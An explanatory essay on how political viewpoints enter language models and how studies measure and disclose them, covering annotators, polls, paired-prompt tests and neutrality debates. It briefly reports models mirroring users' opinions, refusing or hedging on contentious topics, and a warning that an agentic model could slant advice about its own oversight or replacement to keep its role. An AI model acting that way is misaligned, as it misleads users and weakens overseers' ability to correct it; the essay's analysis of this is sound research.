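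"Western" is too simple a label for this result. GPT-4's judgments of everyday actions matched those of volunteers from the countries classed as Confucian as closely as those of volunteers from English-speaking countries. Most of the judgments also came from English-speaking countries, and averaging over more people reduces noise, which alone can make a match look closer. The demographic differences are compatible with Cambo and Gergle's findings, because groups can differ on average even when their members' views overlap heavily. A list of annotators' ages and nationalities is useful evidence of the views a model learned, but it can leave out the most important disagreements.

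In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), thirty crowdsourced annotators rated the fairness of a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for beauty products, and described their own positions. They highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with an aspect of their identity, such as gender or class, and explained the connection. One Black woman drew on her gender when judging the job advertisement and on her ethnicity when judging the beauty products. A fixed demographic profile would not have shown which aspect mattered for each judgement. Another woman first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then realised that its requirement for native English speakers might exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly.

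These explanations have limits as evidence. The woman who changed her mind also criticised a text for excluding people on low incomes, but tagged the passage "gender". Some workers wrote almost nothing, and others found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to acknowledge privilege. The task took 32 minutes on average for two short texts, which would be expensive for a company that needs many thousands of labels. The study shows that annotators can describe their positions, but the researchers did not train a model with the descriptions.

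Some labels may not express anyone's view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so they did not cancel out. A model trained on such data could learn a viewpoint that none of its annotators held.

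### Arguing any side, mirroring and refusing

It is unclear whether some models have a viewpoint, because their answers vary so much between users or contain so little opinion.

A debating student can ask a chatbot for the best case for closing a border and then for the best case for opening it. Neither essay by itself reveals the model's viewpoint, because the student chose the side. A persona also isn't equivalent to a real person. Neuman notes that a model told to write as a poor woman doesn't risk eviction. It may reproduce poor women's vocabulary or average opinions without reproducing how they weigh one concern against another.

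The model's own tendencies can still show when the student compares the essays. One may be better argued, or only one may come with warnings. The model may also refuse to argue some sides, such as the case for expelling citizens of foreign descent. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which a model's own position persisted even when it was assigned a persona. Even if a developer says its model will argue any side, users need tests to learn whether it handles those requests equally well.

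A model that mirrors its users' opinions is harder to describe as having a viewpoint. A supporter of open borders might read that migration enriches a country, while an opponent might read that it lowers wages, and each might conclude that the model agrees with them. Murray-Rust and colleagues count such flattery among what they call collapses, in which an answer no longer shows what position, if any, it reflects. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to argue that chatbots adapt to what people write, but without the reflection on norms that the theory requires of participants in a discussion.

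A model that mirrors its users' views has no stance on migration for its developer to disclose, but the developer can measure and report the model's consistent tendency to agree with users. This tendency may be unintentional. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes accepted false premises in users' instructions, and its developers suspected that this was because few of the training prompts contained false premises.

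A model's refusal to discuss a topic can reflect a viewpoint, even if it seems neutral. If a model refuses to discuss migration but readily discusses vaccination, the difference probably reflects somebody's decisions about which questions are too contentious. Hedging can have a similar origin. When asked about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin, InstructGPT listed unpredictable factors, such as the weight of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. The researchers suspected that this habit came partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge.

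Murray-Rust and colleagues go further and count any neutral tone as a position. It is one in a weak sense, but recording a refusal as a stance for or against migration would be misleading. If every possible output counted as taking a side, readers would learn nothing from being told that a model takes one. It would be more informative to report which subjects a model declines to discuss, and whether it declines requests from both sides equally often.

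### Positions without an accountable speaker

Some philosophers would object that a position must belong to someone who can answer for it. *AI assertion*, a journal article, argues that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs serve to describe things and those who deal with it can sanction it. A columnist who invents statistics may lose readers or a job, but a chatbot has no reputation or salary to lose. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that language models are sensitive to the norms of language but bear no responsibility under them. Leighton warns that if people overlook this difference, developers and deployers may avoid answering for the harm their systems do. In a talk for the NOVA Institute of Philosophy, however, the philosopher Neri Marsili argued that models can make assertions in one sense of the word but not in another.

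Murray-Rust and colleagues accept much of the objection. On their account, someone normally states a position as their own and faces consequences if others challenge it successfully. They concede that models fall short on both counts, but maintain that positionality can describe a model's answers without implying that the model is a speaker, and that accountability belongs to the people and organisations around it.

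A school textbook can tell colonial history from the colonisers' side, and a careful reader can demonstrate this from the text, even though nobody can punish a book and complaints go to the publisher. An enacted viewpoint likewise requires only a pattern in a model's answers. The objection therefore doesn't show that models lack viewpoints, but it does explain why a model's description of itself is a poor substitute for disclosure. If a chatbot introduces itself as a centrist, users can't hold anyone to that statement unless the company stands behind it.

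Murray-Rust and colleagues also acknowledge that it may seem unethical to apply these ideas to corporate products, because scholars developed them to defend people whose knowledge others had dismissed. They answer that the same reasoning can explain why people believe some sources too much as well as why they believe others too little.

### Neuman's view from everywhere

Neuman suggests that having no life of its own might help a model judge fairly. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race, gender or talents, so that nobody could favour themselves. People can't really forget these things, but a model doesn't have them, and the text it was trained on includes writing by and about many kinds of people. Neuman therefore proposes that a model might offer a "view from everywhere" by combining identities, whereas Rawls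 set them aside.

Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and gives several reasons to doubt it. Wealthy and educated people produce more of the text that survives, and outsiders write much of the text about marginalised groups. Fine-tuning may also reward a calm, inclusive style that only sounds impartial. As a test, Neuman proposes asking a model to choose policies for a society of invented peoples (Orins, Belans and Taves), and then for an otherwise identical society of familiar groups. If its recommendations change, it is responding to the names and not only to the groups' circumstances.

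Evidence about training data and annotators counts against the stronger form of the claim. The corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned to one side, and the example answers leaned further. Murray-Rust and colleagues call the supposed everywhere "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address", because particular people selected the corpus, rated the answers and wrote the prompt. Cambo and Gergle's classifiers also suggest that combining many perspectives can produce one that few people share.

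Neuman's point about self-interest holds despite these criticisms, but a model without self-interest can still have a viewpoint, just as a judge with no stake in a case can have strong opinions about it. The advantage may also be smaller for a model that works as an agent with long-term objectives. Neuman warns that such an agent could become an interested party, and that its advice on how closely to oversee it or whether to replace it might help it keep its role.

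## Measuring the viewpoints in a model's answers

A single answer is weak evidence of a model's viewpoint, so researchers collect hundreds or thousands of answers. They may compare these with people's answers to an opinion poll, the model's own answers to opposite requests, or other models' answers, or they may ask readers from both parties to judge them.

### Comparison with opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked language models questions that the polling organisation Pew Research had already asked Americans. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. Pew had recorded its respondents' demographics, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of the whole population or of any of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people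 aged 65 and over.

A poll produces a distribution of answers, for example 40% for one and 30% for another, and the researchers needed the same from a model. Before a language model writes its next word, it computes a probability for every word it might write. The researchers took the probabilities of the answer letters ("A", "B", "C" and so on) and rescaled them to add up to 1. They compared refusals separately.

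They also needed a measure of distance that takes account of the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all", but many common measures treat the two as equally far off. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the answers by one option costs 1, and moving a tenth of them by one option costs 0.1. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1. The score for a question is

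1 − W/(N − 1)

and a model's overall score is the average over all the questions. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical.

Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. The table shows how four imaginary models score against this group.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
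| The group | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Model that reverses the group's answers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Model that always gives the commonest answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Model that picks at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Model that always gives the rarest answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The easiest way to find W is to add up the gaps between the two sets of running totals. After the first three options, the group's totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the reversing model's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so W is 1.0 and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The model that always gives the most common answer has totals of 1, 1 and 1. Its gaps are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so W is again 1.0 and the score is the same.

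These two models get the same score, but a developer would have to shift their answers in opposite directions to correct them. One leans away from the group, while the other reflects only the views of the group's largest faction and leaves out the remaining 60%. The random model scores higher than both, although its answers express no view. The worst possible model still scores 0.33, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that a model agrees with two-thirds of the group.

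Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 groups resembled the general population more closely than any of the models did. Most of the models were about as far from the population as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained only on a corpus were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's fine-tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people.

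One of the fine-tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It leaned liberal, scoring 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. But davinci, which had only been trained on a corpus, scored 0.77 with both groups. It matched liberals better despite having no lean, probably because it spread its answers more widely, as liberals do. Finding a slant therefore requires comparing a model's scores across groups, because a high score with one group doesn't show a lean toward it.

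The overall figure can also hide differences between subjects. For example, even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. All nine models are long out of date, but an auditor can apply the formula to newer ones. When a developer doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, the auditor can ask each question many times and count the answers. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against simply maximising the score, since a model that matched a population perfectly would also reproduce that population's racism.

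### The same request from opposing sides

Chatbot users often want help with an argument, unlike pollsters, who try to word their questions neutrally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, a story or a joke, but from opposing viewpoints. A second model judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The second model also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

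| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The last column matters because Anthropic had recently added instructions on political even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, and it acknowledges that such prompts can make a noticeable difference. GPT-5 had no system prompt in this test, so its 89% may not describe the answers ChatGPT users get.

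A model can score high without balancing each answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. An essay can argue for only one side, provided the other side gets an equally good essay. The test therefore suits requests for advocacy, but where one side's claim is false, it can reward a model for misleadingly presenting equally strong evidence for both.

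The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both judged. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The two graders are consistent with each other, but they could be making the same mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to classify news articles by political leaning, and the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19% of far-left content and 2% of far-right content. These results are a reason to check graders against people from both sides, although classifying articles is a different task from comparing two essays.

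Graders can also interpret the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, graders disagreed most about Llama 4. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Anthropic's scores have since risen. Its September 2026 system card gives 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes the gain to fairer treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic warns that updates to the test have changed some older models' results, so the 2025 figures aren't strictly comparable. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room to distinguish future models.

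*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an October article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic announced a still higher score, 99%, for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. It ran its own 36 pairs on Sonnet and Haiku, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 of them. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

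Paired prompts can't detect a slant in answers to neutral questions, which have no opposite. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes such questions among its roughly 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics in five versions each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version for each side. On the US border with Mexico, for example, the charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one describes the country as being invaded.

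OpenAI's grader, GPT-5 thinking, penalises five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for just one
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

It then gives the answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative ones.

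These numbers depend on OpenAI's own idea of objectivity. The company derived the grading instructions from its Model Spec, and even the reference answers it created as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The evaluation therefore measures how far the viewpoint in the model's answers departs from the one OpenAI intended. Someone who rejects the Model Spec's idea of fair coverage has less reason to care about the result.

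OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. It acknowledges that the rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political responses could show bias, and if one in a thousand did, up to 10% could. Readers would learn much more from the rate among political responses.

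### Ratings by readers from both parties

Unlike either company's main figures, a study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford relies on the judgments of members of the public who disagree with each other about politics. The researchers posed 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to Americans, who compared them head to head and rated their slant. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers also asked participants what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of their suggestions.

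Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on a study in which 10,007 people gave 180,126 ratings of models' answers to 30 questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the questions, participants saw a left lean in nearly every model's answers.

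The strongest part of this evidence is that both Democrats and Republicans saw a left lean. If only Republicans had seen one, their own position could have explained it, but Democrats had no obvious reason to imagine it. The ratings are still perceptions, as the researchers acknowledge, and people may perceive an accurate answer as slanted because the facts favour one party. Participants weren't asked to distinguish such answers from biased ones.

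The researchers also instructed models to answer neutrally, which reduced the perceived lean, particularly among Republicans, and users reported being more satisfied. A developer could therefore improve its rating by adding one line to a system prompt, but the rating might improve because the model drops accurate statements that some readers dislike. Fact-checking the answers before and after the change would show whether the model had dropped such statements.

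### Comparison across developers, languages and countries

American readers judge a model's answers by American standards. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They wanted a method that didn't start from a left–right scale or a list of disputed policies.

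The researchers first asked a model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance. This resembles an ordinary request for information, so the model has no cue that anyone is testing its politics. In a new conversation, they gave the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its English description of Snowden as neutral.

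The researchers labelled each person with the causes they supported or opposed, using 61 tags such as environmentalism or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each tag. They subtracted each language's overall average so that higher ratings for everyone in one language wouldn't look like support for anyone in particular.

The models' answers varied with the language of the question and the developer's home region. Models questioned in English, French or Spanish were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and environmentalism, while their answers in Russian were more critical of the West. American models questioned in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models questioned in Chinese did. With a few exceptions, the Chinese models gave better ratings to Soviet, North Korean,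 Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Alibaba's model was more favourable than Baidu's to people who supported the United States and Europe, which fits Alibaba's more international market. The German model Teuken, which its developers explicitly designed to reflect European values better, differed from all the other models when questioned in French or Spanish.

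The study's title claims more than its data can establish. Buyl and colleagues didn't survey the creators' opinions, and they say they couldn't identify what caused the differences between the models because most developers disclose too little. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so two models could write equally warm descriptions but rate them differently. A single outside grader would have separated the writing from the rating, though it would have had its own leanings.

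These results also conflict with the American readers' ratings. Buyl and colleagues found that, among the American models, Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures and Grok the least, with OpenAI's model closer to Grok. The American readers rated Gemini the most neutral and OpenAI's models the most slanted. Differences in the model versions and the tasks may each explain part of the disagreement, since a model can describe progressive politicians warmly and still give cautious answers about policy. A ranking of models by neutrality is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

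A study of Sweden's 2026 election used another standard, the positions of the parties in parliament. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues, such as whether to nationalise schools. They classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, then compared them with what the parties had said in the campaign. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's positions differed markedly from the other models' on migration, crime and gender.

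An American reader might expect these models to lean left. The same model could easily be centrist by the standards of the Swedish parliament and left-wing by those of the US Congress, because the two have different political centers. The two studies don't show this, since they used different models and questions.

### Whether the results are stable

A viewpoint measurement is of little use if a trivial change to the question reverses it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for this by pairing questions with reversed versions. In one pair, the model is asked whether men and women should have the same rights and whether men should have more rights than women. A model that answers "yes" to both has taken opposite positions, so it is agreeing with the wording rather than expressing a stable view.

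The question format also matters, because questionnaires force a model to choose an option, while in conversation it can explain, qualify or decline. Santurkar and colleagues found that fine-tuned models refused as few as 1–2% of multiple-choice questions, although developers had encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues. The researchers left open whether the liberal lean they measured would also appear in conversation. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes a test that puts questions from national election surveys to models in both formats. The test also varies what the model is told about the user, using 2,700 invented biographies per question that combine different ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education. A score obtained with an anonymous user may therefore not apply to products that retain information about their users.

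A position near the centre of a political questionnaire is hard to interpret because different patterns of answers can produce it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests that very small models may score there because their answers hardly depend on what the questions say, much as the random model in the table came close to the group. A model that always chooses "neutral" would also score in the centre, as would one whose strong left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out.

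The figure that Murray-Rust and colleagues cite for the effect of framing, about 90% of the variance in political-compass answers, comes from *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026). Bućan, Sočec and colleagues gave 70 questions of this type to seven models. Each model answered every question ten times without a persona and ten times with each of 12 personas, which ranged from moderate to extreme, for a total of 63,700 responses. Each persona was a paragraph in the system prompt telling the model what it believed. The "Hardline Social Authoritarian", for instance, regarded human nature as dangerous and sinful.

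The persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic scale and 93% on the scale from progress to tradition. The choice of model explained less than 3% on either scale. The figure of about 90% is correct for this experiment but doesn't describe everyday use, where few people tell a chatbot to take on a persona such as a hardline authoritarian.

The share of variance in models' answers that framing explains depends on how extreme the framings are. Suppose two models' normal answers are 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. If researchers use personas that push each model 40 points to the left or right, the personas explain 98% of the variance. If they only reword the questions for the same models, which moves each model by 2 points either way, the choice of model explains 86%.

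Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the tests, and found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance. Bućan and colleagues varied the personas and found the opposite, which they attribute to this difference in design. They accept that the large share for personas is partly a product of their design, but argue that the small share for models isn't, because a model that resisted the personas would have stood out. They do show that none of the seven models resisted, but the models' share would still have been larger with milder personas.

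The most extreme right-wing economic persona shifted the models by 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart by 38. Six of the seven models started on the left and had further to go to reach the right-wing target, so the larger shift is not evidence that they move right more readily. They ended up about 11 points from the right-wing target and 8 from the left-wing one. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" for 82% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for only 6%, a difference that a single position on the compass would not show.

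A model's answers can change a lot without becoming much like real people's. When Santurkar and colleagues told the older models in their study to answer as members of a particular group, such as Republicans, the models' answers matched that group's poll answers only modestly better, and the models still represented some groups better than others.

### What a published score must specify

To interpret a claim such as "Our model is 94% even-handed", a reader needs to know the standard and the exact product tested, including the model's version, its system prompt, and whether it could search the web. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because choosing sources involves separate systems, so its scores don't cover answers that ChatGPT bases on news articles it finds online. Anthropic's 2026 card reports results with and without its system prompt, which helps companies that write their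 own prompts.

A score should also show which side a model favors. If a model fails 6% of pairs, it might treat conservatives worse in all of those failures, or each side worse in half of them, and a conservative user would care a great deal which it was. OpenAI's finding that charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect is more useful in this respect than its overall score. Results for each topic would help too. Anthropic gives all topics equal weight, so a model could treat abortion and immigration unfairly and still score well by being fair on dozens of issues that few voters care about.

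Readers also need to know how many questions there were, their language, country and format, and who or what graded the answers. If the grader was a model, the developer should report how often it agreed with people from each side, because two models that agree may share a slant. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test or replace the grader. But a developer could train a model on published questions, so an auditor would benefit from keeping some new ones private.

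Finally, a score should come with a margin of error and a range. The margin of error shows how much the score could vary between runs, and Anthropic says this variation can exceed its reported confidence intervals. The range shows how much the score changes when testers deliberately vary the conditions, such as by rewording the questions, translating them or telling the model about the user. An average score at default settings doesn't show this range. A tenants' union that wants a model to argue for renters needs to know how far a system prompt can shift the model's answers, and a public broadcaster needs to know how well the model stays neutral when asked a hostile question.

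## The argument for disclosing a viewpoint instead of claiming neutrality

OpenAI holds that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and since early 2024 Anthropic has trained Claude to answer in a way that wouldn't let anyone identify it as conservative or liberal. Critics think developers should stop promising neutrality and publish their models' slant instead. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite one such proposal, by Conti and Seele, who want programmers to set out their assumptions and political biases so that users can read them in an "AI Positionality Statement". The argument for doing this has four premises:

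1. No model can be fully neutral.
2. Where developers can't remove a slant, people are better off knowing about it.
3. Developers can find out what the slant is and state it.
4. Stating it doesn't make matters worse.

The conclusion needs all four, so someone who agrees that perfect neutrality is impossible can still reject it.

### Whether a model can be neutral

A politically neutral model would favour no political viewpoint over another. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can do this, partly for philosophical reasons. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The political centre isn't neutral either, because moderates have opinions too. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss rent caps helps whoever benefits from the current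 rules. People also couldn't confirm that a model was neutral, because its effects on politics are uncertain and outsiders can't see its developer's true intentions.

Proponents of disclosure argue that a model can reflect the opinions of the people who select its training data and rate its answers. Its answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

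These reasons support a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. A model with moderate opinions has a position, but a model can also report other people's opinions without adopting any. Civility is a value, but committing to it seldom favours one party in an election. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the alternative view that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible if people accept that these rest on values such as tolerance.

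Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A developer therefore can't truthfully say its model is neutral, but it may be able to say the model is more neutral than its rivals. Fisher and colleagues found large differences when they tested several models, all since superseded. GPT-4o presented a range of viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, whereas R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side in about 21% of its answers.

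The researchers propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and judge each by five criteria:

| Approach | What it involves | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | Respects user agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
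| Output transparency | Labelling individual answers as biased | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and topics alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own slant | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | Documenting the model's overall slant | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different slants | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

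The argument for disclosure is an argument for system transparency, which means that a developer documents its model's political biases, where they come from and how they show. Fisher and colleagues rate this as good for usefulness, clarity and user agency, because people can choose a model that suits their purpose. They don't rate it as good for safety or fairness. The model still favours one side, and they cite evidence that a biased model can influence even people who know about the bias.

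The researchers assigned these marks by judgment rather than measurement, and some are generous. Uniform neutrality scores best, but the researchers acknowledge that a model can treat all users alike and still give every one of them a slanted answer. Developers can also combine approaches, for example by training a model to present several viewpoints and then disclosing any slant they still find in testing.

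### Even-handedness as a workable aim

A developer can aim for neutrality if it defines the word in a testable way. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers such a definition. People on the two sides of an issue rate how much they approve of an answer, and *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two sides' average scores, each between 0 and 1. The researchers rule out an answer if another answer would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. Among the remaining answers, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap, |*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>|.

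They tried this on 7,434 Americans and 20 disputes about values, such as abortion and gun control. The questions came from Reddit posts, some of them emotionally charged. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The researchers used five models' ordinary answers, answers that GPT-5.4 wrote for one side only, and "balanced" answers in which GPT-5.4 gave each side a short paragraph. The table shows some of the average scores.

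| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides approved of Grok's ordinary answers almost equally, but both preferred the balanced ones, which is why the definition of neutrality isn't based only on the gap in approval. The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight types on 60% of the issues, and each side liked it nearly as much as an answer that simply agreed with them.

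The same figures show how disclosure could become an excuse for not reducing a slant. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers had a gap of 0.12 in the liberals' favour, and different instructions reduced this to 0.01. A developer that published the first figure and did nothing else would have disclosed a slant that it could almost have eliminated. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn that relying on disclosure of doctors' financial ties to drug companies may replace efforts to reduce such conflicts of interest. They consider this perhaps the most consequential drawback of disclosure.

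Approval is an imperfect measure of neutrality, because a comforting falsehood could please both sides. Stray and colleagues limited this problem by choosing questions about values instead of facts. Some people also dislike balance itself. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying, "There are not two sides of this coin."

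*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a 2026 paper, describes a method for judging neutrality that doesn't depend on approval. Senior experts developed a flowchart that sorts requests by type, applies editorial rules for each type, and ends in a verdict on whether the answer is approximately neutral. The researchers don't claim their definition is the only or best one. A developer that published rules like these would disclose an intended viewpoint, because readers could see what it meant by "neutral" and object to it.

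### What people can do with the knowledge

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain sets three conditions for disclosure to work. People must be able to estimate how much the conflict has influenced what they were told, they must be able to correct for that influence, and the disclosure itself must not cause harm that they fail to correct.

Correcting for a known influence is hard. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States, and offered prizes for accuracy. The students first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. The researchers warned some of them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, and told others that it was random. Students who saw high suggestions still gave higher answers than those who saw low ones, and the type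 of warning made no significant difference.

Unlike those students, a chatbot user can look up the population. Knowing about a slant is therefore more likely to help people choose a source than correct for its bias. A voter who knows that a model leans left can ask the same question of one that leans right. She would find it much harder to work out from the left-leaning answer what a neutral answer would be.

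### Whether developers can find and state the slant

Academics disagree about a similar practice, the positionality statement, in which researchers describe their own backgrounds and beliefs. In *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023), Savolainen, Casey and McBrayer oppose it. They argue that a researcher's position limits what she can say about that position, so her statement can't be credible. They also argue that science reduces bias through collective scrutiny, which doesn't depend on anyone's biography, and that asking scholars to disclose information about themselves undermines the norms that keep research impartial.

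Karhulahti (2024), in *Positionality statements in science*, defends positionality statements when they serve a purpose in a particular study. An ethnographer who decides which observations to write down is in effect part of the measuring equipment, so readers need to know about them. A foreign researcher analysing South Korean medical interviews may miss signals that are obvious to Koreans but notice others more clearly. Karhulahti regards a statement as a set of hypotheses about how someone's position could affect the findings, not a "shopping list" of identities. He opposes making statements compulsory. He concedes that nobody can fully know how well a statement matches the researcher's real position, but points out that readers can't be certain about other reported decisions either, such as which data a researcher excluded.

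Some critics think positionality statements can do harm. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, argue that declaring one's privilege can reinforce the hierarchies it is supposed to expose. *Complicity or accountability?* objects to researchers in global health who list their race, gender and class as if this alone made their work ethically sound. A company could likewise publish a frank account of its staff's politics without changing its model.

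A development team's account of its own politics has the weakness that Savolainen and his co-authors describe, because nobody will think to list an assumption that everyone on the team considers obvious. The number of contributors also makes such an account difficult. For studies with many authors, Karhulahti suggests replacing hundreds of statements with a fixed-answer survey, and a developer could survey its annotators in the same way. But outsiders can measure the slant in a model's answers without relying on anyone's self-knowledge, which is much closer to the collective scrutiny that the critics recommend. Developers are therefore in a better position to state their model's enacted viewpoint than their own positionality.

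Tests cover only the conditions their designers thought to include. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading criteria to requests in different languages and found that models' neutrality varied with the language. A developer that tested only in English could publish a statement about its model's neutrality that was wrong for many of its users.

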